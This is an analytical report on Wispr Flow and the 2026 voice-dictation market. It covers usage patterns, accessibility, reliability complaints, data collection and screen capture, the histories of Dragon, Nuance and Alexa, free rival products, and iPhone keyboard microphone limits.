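People who "talk to AI" may be dictating, holding a spoken conversation, or giving commands. In dictation, their speech becomes text that they can read before sending. In a spoken conversation, such as with ChatGPT's voice mode, the software talks back. With a command, such as asking Alexa for a timer, the software acts and there is usually nothing to check. A survey that doesn't separate these uses would count someone who sets a kitchen timer by voice every evening but types everything else as a daily voice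 user. Flow mainly serves dictation, while Menlo's hopes for "voice-to-outcome" depend on commands.

AI companies' own records of voice use would leave out many of Wispr's customers. Claude's mobile apps turn a spoken prompt into text and then treat it as a typed one, according to Anthropic's *What personal data is collected when using dictation*. Anthropic can count these prompts because its app records the speech. But Flow pastes text into the message box, where it looks much like text copied from a document.

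Journalists in several countries wrote about the habit in 2026. Il Post's *Tanti preferiscono parlarci, con le AI* (2026) reported that spoken instructions were spreading, especially at work. Brejlová, in *Klávesnice může být příští obětí umělé inteligence*, described Czechs who sort out their thoughts while assigning work by voice, the opposite of what most of the Auckland students reported. Schwartz (2026), in *I talked to ChatGPT all day instead of typing*, enjoyed talking more than expected. These articles show that the habit has spread beyond Silicon Valley, but not how common it is. That a day of talking to a computer was still novel enough for an article suggests that most people don't yet do it.

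Kothari can see Flow's usage data, and in a post quoted in Open Magazine's *Listening Post*, he wrote that nobody had yet built a voice interface that people depend on throughout the day and across all their apps. He meant this as an ambition, but Flow was already on the market.

Chinese users adopted voice input before Silicon Valley did, according to Huxiu's *语音输入崛起* (2026), which credits years of phone use and a good fit between speech recognition and pinyin, the spelling of Chinese in Latin letters. iFlytek's popular keyboard app recognises more than 200 dialects. Yet Huxiu says software makers are still trying to turn voice from an auxiliary feature into a basic way of using a computer. Typing has survived even though Ruan and colleagues found that speech was 2.9 times as fast as typing in both Mandarin and English.

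### Longer answers to AI agents

Speech can also change what people bother to say. nurguteszeug's *Wispr Flow* (2026) describes a blogger's long sessions with an AI agent that keeps asking questions and offering three options. Often none is quite right. The blogger might want to combine two of them and add a condition, but typing that takes five sentences, so it is easier to press the key for option A. The blogger stopped settling for option A after switching to spoken answers.

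If the five sentences came to 75 words, typing them at 50 words per minute would take 90 seconds, and saying them at 150 would take 30 seconds. This is one person's experience, but it fits Crook's argument that people tell an AI model more when they talk.

Even heavy use takes little time. A screenshot of the app in Willsey's *Dictate with Wispr Flow* shows 30 days, 50,300 words and a speed of 158 words per minute. If all the words came from those 30 days, Willsey dictated about 1,700 a day, which takes 11 minutes at that speed. If Wispr has three million users, the average is 180 words a day, and Willsey dictated more than nine times as much.

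### Whispering in the office

The best-known accounts of dictation at work come from Silicon Valley. Huxiu relays a Wall Street Journal report of AI start-ups with microphones on their desks, where visitors feel they have walked into a high-end call centre. It credits Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder, with spreading the term "voicepilled". Doolpa's *Wispr Flow* says Hoffman also appears in Wispr's case studies as a full-time user, so he isn't a neutral observer.

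The usual objections to dictating around other people, according to Huxiu, are that it feels awkward, disturbs colleagues, and can reveal confidential information. Whispering helps with all three, and by September it was common enough to be the subject of a feature article, *The future of work sounds like whispering to your computer* (Ghoshal, 2026). But whispers are harder for software to transcribe. In January, Garg (2026) observed in *Why transcription quality can fluctuate (and what to do when it does)* that people often mumble or speak more quietly as they get comfortable with Flow, which makes it less accurate. His own results are worse when he speaks softly. Canto tied for first on quiet or distant speech in Wispr's September tests.

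A microphone close to the mouth is the simplest remedy. Sound from a small source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a microphone 5 centimetres away receives the voice about 20 decibels louder than one at 50 centimetres, while room noise stays roughly the same. That is about the difference between ordinary speech and a whisper. But even in a good recording, a whispered "bat" and "pat" are harder to tell apart because the vocal cords don't vibrate in a whisper.

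Dictation doesn't require expensive equipment. Kothari told The Deep View that watching employees talk to their computers through $10 microphones helped persuade him to switch. The wireless earphones many office workers already wear can be worse. Garg warns that Bluetooth microphones, such as those in AirPods, often cut off the beginning or end of what a person says. Apple's Mac Mini has no built-in microphone, which Huxiu says became an embarrassment once programmers started talking to their computers.

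Other companies are trying to remove the sound. In October, *Subvocal’s glasses promise to let you talk to your computer* (Mangalam, 2026) described glasses meant to work in complete silence. Wispr abandoned the same goal in 2024. Kothari told The Deep View that Wispr's device had required people to change two behaviours at once, by wearing something new and using voice as their main input. Subvocal's glasses would require both changes too, although more people have now tried dictation.

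Dictation also fails in some offices for technical reasons. Flow needs an internet connection, and Doolpa notes that it won't work behind a corporate firewall that blocks outside AI services. DictaFlow's *The Wispr Flow Trust Gap* (2026) points to remote desktops, where employees control a distant computer through a window on their own. The clipboard and cursor can behave unpredictably there, which is a problem for any app that pastes its text. The explanation is sound, though DictaFlow has reason to emphasise the problem because it sells a competing product for these offices.

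### Who gains the most

Wispr's founders told Garfinkle that Flow is useful to people with ADHD, dyslexia, blindness or quadriplegia. Kothari gave the example of a friend's blind father, who had learned to distrust voice tools because of Siri's mistakes but now sends messages with Flow. Willsey looked into dictation because of an injury.

These are anecdotes, some from people selling the product, but there is good reason to expect large gains. Suppose an injury limits someone to typing 10 words per minute, so that a 200-word message takes 20 minutes. Speaking it at 150 words per minute takes 80 seconds. In Larson and Mowatt's experiment, correcting errors by voice took about 3.3 times as long as with an on-screen keyboard, which would raise the 8 seconds per error assumed earlier to about 26. At Canto's error rate for everyday English, the message would still take about four minutes, including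 corrections. Speech would be nearly five times as fast as typing for this person, compared with 1.8 times for an average typist on a computer.

Mistakes may also be harder for these users to find and fix. A blind person usually checks a message by having a screen reader speak it, but "their" and "there" sound identical. Dictation lets a dyslexic person write without spelling, but the software's mistakes are usually correctly spelled words, which a spell checker is likely to miss. A person who can't press keys needs some other way to place the cursor and start the recording.

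Wispr has made Flow more accessible in some ways. Its *Keyboard navigation and screen reader accessibility* explains how to use Flow without using a mouse or seeing the screen, and acknowledges gaps that differ by platform. In late November 2026, Releasebot listed new sounds in Flow's iPhone keyboard that mark the start and end of a recording. Without them, blind users may not know whether the app is listening.

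The people who gain most from voice input are often those who have the most trouble using a keyboard. Their experience is a strong argument for the product, but it is little help in predicting whether fast typists will switch.

People who mix languages are potentially a much larger group. Wispr launched in India in April 2026 with support for Hinglish and an Android app, and Toolradar's *Wispr Flow in the Media*, a collection of press summaries, includes the company's claim that growth accelerated after the Hinglish rollout. But Wispr was also running a marketing campaign in India, and its Android app was only a few months old, so any of these could have brought in users. A March headline in the collection calls India Wispr's biggest market, while the text beneath it quotes Kothari as saying it is the second-largest.

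In November, Wispr said Canto-2 had the lowest Hindi error rate of any multilingual model on Hugging Face's public test, according to Releasebot, though that result doesn't cover Hinglish.

### The complaints of summer 2026

Users had complained for months that Flow's output was getting worse. In his January post, Garg denied that Wispr had secretly downgraded its model and said the cause was almost always an audio problem, such as background noise or the wrong microphone. By 30 April, the company had a help page called *Transcription suddenly got worse or feels less accurate*. In June and July, Wispr traced some of the errors to its own software.

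Garg may have been right about the complaints he had seen in January, but by summer, users who blamed the software were right at least some of the time. Users can investigate a problem by downloading the recording from Flow's history and playing it back, as Garg explains in his post. If the recording is complete but words are missing from the text, Wispr treats that as a serious bug.

*Wispr Flow asked its haters what was wrong* (Vargas, 2026) reports that Wispr publicly asked its critics in July what was wrong and received more than 700 responses. The first visible change let users move the Flow Bar, the app's desktop control. Vargas noted that the broader reliability improvements were still unproven.

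Seven hundred complaints can't show how many users were unhappy. If Wispr had three million users, about one in 4,300 responded, and the company had specifically invited critics. Satisfied users had little reason to answer, and many who had left probably never saw the request.

The responses are much more useful for finding faults. If 1% of critics would mention a fault, about seven of the 700 should do so, and the chance that none would is less than one in 1,000. A company can then reproduce and fix the fault without knowing how common it is.

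On Product Hunt, where people go to discover new software, Flow scored 4.7 out of 5 from 67 reviews (*Wispr Flow*). On Trustpilot, a general site for reviewing companies, it had 2.7 in April 2026, according to Doolpa. The reviews cover different periods, but such a large gap probably reflects who chooses to review on each site more than changes in the app.

Since the summer, Wispr has added a warning that appears as soon as the microphone picks up no sound, according to an October entry on Releasebot. People no longer finish a dictation before finding out that the app recorded nothing. Canto and Canto-2 also lowered the error rate in Wispr's own tests, but those tests don't cover the cleanup stage, where some of the summer's faults arose. A better measure would be the share of dictations that the same users edited each month from spring to autumn.

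### What Flow collects

Garg told Garfinkle that privacy and security are "the foundation for earning ambient access to your life". Flow already has a good deal of access, because it always sends audio to the cloud for transcription, according to Wispr's *Data Controls*. Wispr's *Security and privacy overview* states that the data is processed and stored in the United States. Wispr encrypts the data in transit and in storage but holds the keys itself, because its servers have to process the audio.

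Flow can also send text from the screen through a feature called Context Awareness. If a user is replying to an email from someone named Siobhan, Flow can read the name from the email and spell it correctly. Wispr's *Context Awareness*, updated on 2 December, lists what Flow may collect on a computer: the text around the cursor, other text in the app, the conversation and its participants, and file names in programming tools. Flow skips banking apps and standard password fields, but on a Mac it may read non-standard password fields on websites.

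Users can change four settings on a computer:

| Setting | Default | What happens when it is off |
|---|---|---|
| Context Awareness | On | Flow reads only the text next to the cursor and keeps it on the device, but still sends the app's name and usually the website's domain |
| Screen capture | Off | Flow takes no screenshots |
| Improve the model for everyone | On for Free and Pro, off for Enterprise | Wispr doesn't keep the audio or text or train on them, but keeps details such as the time, word count and app |
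| Dictation cloud storage | On | Wispr's help pages disagree |

The setting "Improve the model for everyone", which turns data sharing on, replaced Privacy Mode, which turned it off. Neither setting keeps audio on the user's computer. Wispr says its agreements with outside AI providers stop them from training on customers' data, whichever setting the user chooses.

Turning sharing off doesn't withdraw earlier recordings, because each dictation keeps the sharing status it had when the user made it, according to Wispr's *Manage data sharing, cloud storage and local history*. A user who reports a bad transcript gives Wispr permission to keep that dictation and train on it. Even with sharing off, Wispr collects details that can be revealing without the dictated words, such as that someone was dictating on a clinic's website at 2 a.m.

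Wispr's documents are sometimes inconsistent. The help page of 21 November says that the cloud storage setting saves transcripts and audio on Wispr's servers, but the security overview of 4 December says the setting "doesn't currently change what Wispr stores". Wispr's *Privacy Policy* refers to users who "enable the optional Context Awareness feature", although the feature is on by default. These may be drafting mistakes, but they make it hard for a careful user to give informed consent.

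Wispr can also collect other people's data. Context Awareness can send it messages that a colleague wrote, and Garg notes that the microphone may pick up nearby conversations. Those people haven't agreed to Wispr's terms. This matters for sales to companies, where administrators can turn Context Awareness off for everyone on the Enterprise plan but not on the Growth plan.

Anthropic says it deletes the audio of a dictated prompt after converting it to text and doesn't train models on the user's voice. It keeps the text of the chat. Someone who uses Flow to dictate to Claude sends the audio to Wispr and the resulting text to Anthropic.

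### The dispute over screen capture

Doolpa describes a viral Reddit thread from February 2026 that accused Flow of regularly taking screenshots of the active window and sending them to the cloud. It says Wispr's chief technology officer acknowledged the issue and the company then changed its privacy controls. Doolpa cites no source, and other accounts from that month describe different complaints. DictaFlow discusses a viral post about a failure to paste text and a clause in Wispr's terms. *Wispr Flow Review* (Ilfat, 2026) mentions unclear collection of context, constant network traffic and an app that kept adding itself to the computer's startup programs.

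Ilfat, who works for another competitor, says Garg acknowledged the problems, promised more transparency and apologised for banning the user who first raised them. That episode seems to have happened before 2026. In a Product Hunt review from March 2025 or earlier, a reviewer made nearly the same complaints, asked whether Flow captures the screen, and said Wispr had removed them from its Slack group for asking. Doolpa may have combined two or more disputes.

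The evidence that Flow read text from the screen is firmer. Wispr stated in a May 2024 policy, before the app's release, that Flow gathers what is on the user's screen. In *How Wispr Flow Ate My Spacebar* (2026), a software engineer examined the app's logs in April after the spacebar stopped working. Flow had wrongly registered the Option key as held down. Because Option and space together started dictation, Flow blocked 145 spacebar presses in under ten minutes.

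The logs also showed Flow sending screen text, app names and web addresses along with the audio, and uploading details of each dictation even with data sharing off. Wispr's current help pages describe both practices. The engineer's evidence for screenshots is weaker, because Flow's database on the computer had a field for them, but that alone doesn't show that the app used it. The engineer also noted that the field didn't seem to be filled for every dictation.

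On 28 October 2026, Wispr still stated on its help page that Flow "works from text and does not take screenshots". By 2 December, it had replaced that statement with a description of the screen-capture option. If a user turns this option on, Flow takes a screenshot during dictation and sends it to Wispr, which reads names from it. A copy can remain in the history on the user's computer.

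## The market record of speech products, from Dragon to the rivals of 2026

Other companies sold dictation software before Wispr, and its investors' expectation that people will stop typing isn't new. Several earlier speech products attracted plenty of users, but paying customers were much harder to find.

### Dragon and Lernout & Hauspie

James and Janet Baker, a married couple who researched speech recognition, founded Dragon Systems in Massachusetts in 1982. Their program DragonDictate cost $9,000 in 1990 and made users pause after every word. Dragon NaturallySpeaking, released in 1997, let them talk in whole sentences. It went on sale for $695, which would buy nearly five years of Flow's Pro plan today. Dragon soon had to lower the price because IBM released a much cheaper competitor, ViaVoice, within months.

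In 2000 the Bakers sold Dragon to Lernout & Hauspie, a Belgian speech technology company, for about $580 million in its shares. That August, the Wall Street Journal reported that some of Lernout & Hauspie's supposed customers in South Korea had bought little or nothing from it. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in November, and its shares became worthless. A year later ScanSoft, an American software company, bought much of the Belgian company's speech technology, including Dragon, for about $39.5 million, or 7% of what Lernout & Hauspie had paid for Dragon alone.

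Lernout & Hauspie failed because it had invented revenue, so its collapse is weak evidence about the demand for dictation, but it does bear on how far to trust a fast-growing company's figures. Its accounts had been audited, and Microsoft was a shareholder. Nothing suggests that Wispr has invented revenue. Its well-informed investors make its growth figures more credible but don't prove them.

### Nuance and the doctors

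ScanSoft merged with a competitor, Nuance, in 2005 and took its name. Nuance kept selling Dragon to the public, but it made most of its money from hospitals and doctors. Microsoft agreed in April 2021 to buy the company for $19.7 billion, including its debt, and completed the purchase in March 2022. Microsoft said at the time that more than 55% of physicians and 75% of radiologists in the United States used Nuance's products.

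Medicine suited dictation even when the software made many mistakes. Doctors had dictated their notes for decades, and hospitals paid people to type them up. Nuance didn't have to persuade doctors to start dictating, and hospitals could compare the software's price with their existing typing bill. Medical notes also use a specialised vocabulary that a supplier can learn, and doctors can't skip writing them because hospitals need them for billing.

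Most of Wispr's customers have no such bill. An office worker who types slowly loses working time, but that time doesn't appear as an expense in any budget that Flow could reduce. Wispr can try to sell to hospitals too, and The Next Web lists HIPAA, the American health privacy law, among the standards Wispr says it meets. But in hospitals it would compete with Microsoft, which now owns Dragon.

Microsoft bought Nuance for about 13 times its annual revenue of roughly $1.5 billion. If Wispr's revenue is $100 million, its investors valued it at 20 times revenue, despite its much shorter record. Only faster growth would justify the higher multiple.

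### Alexa

Amazon released Alexa in November 2014 with the Echo, a speaker that answered spoken requests. By 2023 Amazon had sold more than 500 million Alexa devices. People clearly will talk to a computer if it is convenient, at least at home.

Amazon sold its Alexa devices cheaply and expected to earn money when people used them to shop. Most users asked for timers, music and the weather instead, which brought in little. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Amazon's devices business had lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. That business also makes Kindle readers, Fire TV sticks and Ring doorbells, so Alexa didn't necessarily cause the whole loss.

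Wispr's business is safer than Alexa's in one respect, because it charges its heaviest users a subscription. But Alexa's history is a reason for caution about voice-to-outcome, the software Wispr hopes will carry out requests. Hundreds of millions of people could set a timer by voice with Alexa, but they valued that very little. People will pay only for software that handles harder requests. Amazon launched a more capable version, Alexa+, in 2025 at $19.99 a month, but included it in Prime, its shopping membership, so most of the likely customers had no reason to pay for it separately.

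### Was the technology the problem?

Wispr's investors reply that earlier products failed because they weren't good enough. Menlo Ventures argued in its Series A post that correcting dictated text used to take longer than typing it. Rosenthal and colleagues likewise think voice products were bad for years, until AI models became good enough to fix them.

This is mostly right for Dragon's generation. In IBM's 1999 tests, even people who had practised dictation for weeks entered text more slowly than typists. It also fits Alexa, if Rastrow is right that the assistants recognized people's words correctly but couldn't determine what people wanted.

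The years after that are harder to explain. In 2016 Ruan and colleagues found that speech was nearly three times as fast as typing on a phone, with corrections included. Vanian reported in *Google Challenges Apple's Siri in Dictating Messages* (2017) that Google had added free voice typing, which Android users already had, to its iPhone keyboard. Apple had offered its own dictation on the iPhone since 2011. So for about ten years most smartphone users have had a free and faster way to write short messages, but they have mostly kept typing.

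Investors can fairly answer that raw transcripts were still unpleasant to use. People dictating real messages hesitate and change their minds, and software could not reliably clean up such speech until large language models arrived. If that is why people kept typing, the record before about 2023 has little bearing on Flow. But if they kept typing because they were around other people, or because they think better at a keyboard, better software will help less. Each explanation is probably true of some people, and the market record can't show how much each one mattered.

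### Free dictation in 2026

Better language models helped Wispr's competitors too. During 2026, several companies gave away dictation or added it to products people already had.

| Date in 2026 | Product | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 23 June | Speechify voice typing on iPhone and Mac | No extra cost |
| 15 July | Willow's iPhone keyboard | Free, without the earlier word limit |
| 1 September | Meta's Muse Voice Transcribe | Included in the Meta AI app for Mac |
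| 14 September | Improved Apple dictation in iOS 27 | Included with recent, expensive devices |
| 29 October | Granola voice typing | Free, unlimited words |
| 19 November | Live dictation in ChatGPT | Included in every plan |

Speechify, best known for an app that reads text aloud, extended voice typing to all of its iPhone and Mac users, according to Mendes (2026) in *Speechify brings voice typing to all iPhone and Mac users*. Willow is a closer competitor because dictation is its main business. Mehrotra (2026) reported in *You no longer need Willow’s Pro plan for unlimited AI dictation on your iPhone* that Willow had stopped limiting how much free users can dictate with its iPhone keyboard, while Flow limits free iPhone users to 750 words a week.

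Apple's upgrade could matter most because Apple sells so many devices. In the June announcement of its new Siri, Apple (2026) promised "polished text", with capital letters, punctuation and formatting added as the user speaks. According to MacRumors' *Advanced AI Dictation Not Enabled by Default in iOS 27 Beta* (2026), the model behind it has 20 billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, which is too many for a phone's working memory. The phone therefore keeps the whole model in storage and uses only one to four billion parameters at a time, which a small piece of software selects for each request.

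Apple asked people to compare the new system's results with those of its previous dictation system. They preferred the new one 44.7% of the time and the old one 17.6%, presumably with no preference in the remaining 37.7%. Apple didn't include Flow in the comparison, so the result doesn't show whether the new system is better than Flow. But the evaluators also judged how well each system handled hesitations, captured the meaning and got the style right, which is the kind of editing Wispr charges for.

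Many Apple customers can't use the new system yet. It needs 12 gigabytes of memory, which rules out the standard iPhone 17, and it was off by default in the first test version of iOS 27. Apple also tied it to the new Siri, which wasn't initially available on iPhones and iPads in the European Union, or on any device in China. These limits may protect Wispr less than they seem to, since people who pay $144 a year for dictation are probably more likely than most to own a recent Mac or an expensive iPhone. Pandey (2026), in *iOS 27 arrives with a smarter Siri and fixes you’ll actually notice*, reported the public release on 14 September, four weeks after Wispr announced its round.

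Pritchard (2026), in *iOS 27 beta has new and improved dictation software*, dictated a whole article to the test version but couldn't format it by voice alone. That limitation might frustrate a journalist, but it would hardly affect someone sending a text message.

Meta's model runs in its coding tool and in its Mac app, which lets users dictate into other programs. Hall (2026), in *Meta launches Muse Voice Transcribe for real-time voice dictation on Mac*, reports that Meta trained the model on more than 70 languages and had validated 25 by launch. The model writes easy words quickly and waits for more context on hard ones. It also handles speakers who switch languages mid-sentence, an improvement Wispr had promised for Flow two weeks earlier.

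The ChatGPT update bears most directly on Menlo's argument because it concerns the text box people use to prompt an AI model. *ChatGPT Adds Live Dictation and Drops 10-Minute Recording Limit* (Levytam, 2026) reports that words now appear while the user is speaking. The feature works only in ChatGPT, so people who write in many programs may still want Flow, but someone who dictates only ChatGPT prompts has less reason to pay for it.

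People can also choose from many smaller apps. Mehta wrote a 20-word sentence about how many dictation apps there were and linked each word to a different page. One link leads to Google's dictation app, Eloquent, and another to Dragon, which is still on sale 29 years after NaturallySpeaking came out. Some apps are open source, so anyone can use and change their code for free. OpenAlternative's *OpenTypeless* describes one that runs on Windows, macOS and Linux and can adapt the text to the program the user is writing in. Users connect it to a speech recognition service of their choice, which may charge them.

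### Why dictation could become a commodity

A product becomes a commodity when buyers see little difference between versions, and competition pushes the price down towards the cost of supplying it. Several features of dictation make this likely.

Speech recognition, the main component of a dictation app, is cheap and easy to get. Developers can run OpenAI's Whisper on their own computers for free, or pay for a stronger model by the minute. OpenAI charged $0.006 a minute for Whisper when it began selling access in 2023. Someone who dictates 1,000 words a day talks for about 200 minutes a month, which would cost $1.20 to transcribe at that price. Flow's Pro plan costs $12 to $15 a month. Wispr also has to pay for staff, free users and the language model that edits the text, but a competitor with modest ambitions could charge much less.

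Small teams can now build the rest of the app. Mehta says this is easy with "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program and an AI model writes it. *Building the Perfect Keyboard and Dictation for Me, Part 1* (Viticci, 2026) describes a journalist's attempt to make a personal dictation keyboard this way, which began in December as an offhand experiment that Viticci didn't expect to work. One of Mehta's readers replied that he had used freely available models to build a Mac app that transcribes and summarises meetings. Most people will never build their own dictation software, but they can install a free app if a few enthusiasts like these release one.

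Larger companies can afford to give dictation away because they earn their money elsewhere. Apple sells phones, OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions and Granola sells meeting notes. Free dictation is worth offering if it keeps their customers from leaving. Apple has the lowest running costs. Unlike Wispr, which has to process every word on a server, Apple runs its model on the customer's own device and pays nothing for additional words.

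Wispr is in a weaker position because dictation is the product it sells. In an email quoted by Fortune (2026), Kraning called dictation "how you get in the door", which suggests Menlo expects the larger profits to come from other products. If so, Wispr could survive even if the price of dictation fell to zero. But it would need those other products sooner, and the August valuation would depend more on software that Wispr hasn't released.

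### Does anyone use free dictation?

Kraning replies that free dictation has existed for a decade and almost nobody uses it. If anything, it has existed for longer, and "almost nobody" is an exaggeration. In Foley and colleagues' 2020 experiment, 9 of the 28 participants had used dictation more than once or twice, and about one in nine of the Auckland students spoke at least one prompt when they had the choice. Neither group represents the public, but the results suggest that a minority of people do dictate.

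Kraning's answer also depends on why people ignored the free products. If they didn't like dictating, Wispr has a smaller market than its investors hope. If the free products were poor, as his argument requires, a better free product could win those people over. 9to5Mac's *Aqua Voice shows just how good Mac dictation could be if Apple really tried* supports the second explanation. The reviewer, who already dictated most short messages, found Aqua, a specialist app, far better than the Mac's built-in dictation. The review apparently predates Apple's upgrade, and Apple has been trying to close the gap it describes.

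The free products of 2026 are much closer to Flow than those of 2016 were. *Granola's new voice typing feature lets you ditch the keyboard* (Agarwal, 2026) describes software that, much like Flow, turns speech into polished text in any app, including emails and detailed AI prompts. The fact that people long neglected raw transcription is therefore a poor guide to how they will treat free dictation that also edits.

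Launch announcements don't show how many people use these features, so Kraning may still turn out to be right. Wispr announced its 100-billion-word total on 30 October, only a day after Granola released voice typing, so the total was too early to show any effect from that release. Granola also can't explain why Flow's word count grew more slowly between August and October than Wispr's reported revenue growth would suggest. Apple's and Meta's releases came during that period and might have had a small effect. Wispr still lists Pro at $15 a month, so free competitors haven't yet forced it to cut its main price.

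### Is dictation harder to build than it looks?

Deedy Das of Menlo makes a different defence in the post quoted by Carey, writing that seemingly simple products such as voice dictation "hide a ton of this complexity under the hood". Das was referring to the work of running and growing the company as well as the code.

Wispr's troubles support Das's view. Flow has to return edited text within a second, on four operating systems, in whatever program the user has open. Faults like those Wispr found in the summer wouldn't show up in a weekend project until many people used it. Mehta likewise calls these apps easy to build but difficult to scale.

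But competitors can now buy some of the difficult parts. A start-up can use Meta's model through its developer service and get mixed-language recognition without doing the research. Superwhisper, a much less prominent company, built a model that beat Wispr's Flow in Superwhisper's own tests, though Wispr has since replaced the software tested. Granola already had a large enough business to offer dictation to its existing customers.

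Das's argument is therefore strong against hobbyists but weak against Apple, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which have solved harder engineering problems for far more people. A specialist might still beat them by giving dictation higher priority. Apple's dictation lagged behind the specialists' for years, even though the company had the staff and money to improve it.

### The iPhone's microphone

Dictation apps also depend on the companies that make the devices. Apple lets other companies replace the iPhone's standard keyboard but doesn't let their keyboards use the microphone. Apple's *Custom Keyboard*, an archived developer guide from the time of iOS 8 (2014), states that "dictation input is not possible". Apple's own keyboard has a microphone button that works immediately.

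Apple's reason was privacy. MacStories' *On the Limitations of iOS Custom Keyboards* reports an Apple spokesperson's warning that a malicious keyboard with a microphone could listen to people without their knowledge. The article raises the possibility that a coloured status bar could warn users instead. In 2020 Apple added an orange dot that appears whenever an app is using the microphone, but it kept the restriction on keyboards.

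Developers found a way around the restriction by splitting the work between the keyboard and its main app, which can use the microphone. A developer's question on Apple's forum, *iOS 26.4 — How to return from main app to host app*, sets out the usual steps:

1. The user taps a microphone button on the keyboard while writing in another app, such as Safari.
2. The keyboard opens its own main app.
3. The main app records the speech and turns it into text.
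4. The user goes back to Safari, where the keyboard inserts the text.

The same developer says a keyboard can use about 30 to 48 megabytes of memory. That is less than half a percent of the 12 gigabytes Apple requires for its new dictation model, so a keyboard also can't run a comparable model itself.

Returning to the original app is awkward because Apple offers developers no approved way to do it automatically. Some apps used unofficial methods until iOS 26.4 blocked them, according to iTouch.hu's *Harmadik féltől származó hangalapú szövegbevitel iPhone-on* (2026). Wispr Flow now takes users back only when it can identify a way to do so, and otherwise they have to swipe along the bottom of the screen, according to its help page *Adapting to iOS 26.4* (2026), last updated on 13 November. For a five-word message, that swipe could take up most of the time saved by speaking.

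Many apps keep the microphone session open in the background after the first dictation, so the user can dictate again without leaving the current app. But *Custom keyboard*, a developer's post on Apple's forum, points out that a rule meant to protect privacy now encourages apps to hold the microphone for longer than they need it. If Apple let keyboards use the microphone, but only after a tap, the phone could switch it off at the end of each dictation. The same post cites a rule that keyboards must not open any app except Settings, so dictation keyboards depend on a method that Apple could forbid.

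Raycast, which makes an app for finding files and running commands, has also added dictation. In November 2026 Johan Thorell, who works there, found a way to start recording from the iPhone keyboard without leaving the current app. Saidi (2026), in *Raycast has solved keyboard dictation without main app round-trip*, explains that the keyboard contains a small web page, which requests microphone access as a website would. The iPhone's browser software records the sound in a separate process, so the limit on keyboards doesn't apply. Raycast released the feature on 19 November.

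Thorell shared the method publicly, and another developer posted code that anyone could copy. Saidi, who works on KeyboardKit, a set of tools for building keyboards, had a version ready for customers two days after Raycast's release, according to *KeyboardKit 11.3* (Saidi, 2026). By 24 November every popular dictation keyboard, including Wispr Flow, had adopted the method, according to *iOS* (Olma, 2026). Pandey (2026), in *Third-party voice typing on iPhone finally works the way it should*, welcomed the change, saying it made voice typing far less frustrating.

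The best improvement to iPhone dictation keyboards in years came from a company with a different main product, and all its competitors had it within a week. Wispr benefited as much as anyone, so it gained no advantage over the others. This is some evidence against the view that dictation companies can protect themselves through hard engineering.

The improvement may not last. Saidi expects so many apps to use the method that Apple may disable it and start rejecting keyboards that ask for the microphone. KeyboardKit therefore labels the method experimental. If Apple disabled it, Flow would have to go back to switching apps, while Apple's free dictation would still start with one tap. Apple could do this simply to close a gap in its privacy rules, without intending to harm Wispr.

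Other restrictions remain whatever Apple does about the microphone. The iPhone replaces other companies' keyboards with its own for passwords and phone numbers, and developers can block those keyboards throughout their apps. Apple's guide lists banking and American health privacy rules as reasons to do so. Flow's keyboard may therefore be unavailable in some apps used in medicine, the field where dictation has made money the longest.

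Wispr has more freedom on the other systems it supports. On Android, Flow's floating bubble can record without a keyboard, and on computers the app can paste text almost anywhere. But Google, Microsoft and Apple set the rules on those systems too, and all three sell or give away their own dictation.

### Notetakers and the Fn key

Wispr now sells more than dictation. On 5 August 2026, twelve days before it announced the round, it launched Notetaker, which records meetings, transcribes them and writes a summary with a list of tasks. *The AI dictation app everyone is talking about just got a powerful new Notetaker* (Sharma, 2026) describes a "What did I miss?" button for people who lose track of a meeting. Notetaker can also research the other participants beforehand, which Sharma found a bit creepy. At launch it ran only on the Mac.

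A dictation company can add meeting notes fairly cheaply, because both products need accurate transcription, a list of unusual names and a language model to tidy the result. It can also charge for them. On Flow's Growth plan, meeting notes add $10 a month to the price of dictation. A record of a user's meetings could help with voice-to-outcome too, since software can better interpret a request about an earlier decision if it has a record of that decision.

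The new market is at least as crowded as the old one. Carey names Fireflies, Read AI and Granola as established competitors, and notes that Zoom, Microsoft Teams and Google Meet have built-in transcripts and summaries. Wispr therefore faces free competition here too. Microsoft was also preparing to let companies block outside AI bots from Teams. Notetaker may avoid the block, because Sharma says it works even in informal conversations as long as it can get the audio, which suggests that it doesn't need to join a call as a participant.

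Wispr openly courted Granola's customers by offering to import their old meeting notes with one click. Twelve weeks later, Granola began offering unlimited dictation for free. Speechify, Fireflies and Monologue have also worked on both dictation and meeting notes, according to Mehta, who argues that there is "only so much voice to capture" at work. A company that handles what people say to their computers will eventually want to handle what they say to each other, and vice versa.

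Both apps use the Fn key to start dictation, which caused a minor conflict. Users can change the setting, but more conflicts are likely, since Raycast's *Dictation* explains how to assign the same key to a third app.

In the best-known story of the episode, a user named Sumanth Puram switched to Granola's dictation after Wispr's email about it. Puram's post had 82,500 views and 1,360 likes by the time Mehta wrote about it. Another user called Wispr's message an "absolute banger of an email".

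The post spread because it was funny, and its popularity doesn't show how many people left. Even if all 1,360 people who liked it had cancelled a $144 subscription, Wispr would have lost about $196,000 a year, or 0.4% of the lowest revenue figure considered earlier. Puram's reasoning is more worrying for Wispr than the likes. He already had Granola on his computer, so trying its dictation cost him nothing, and many of Flow's other customers probably have at least one app that now offers dictation too.
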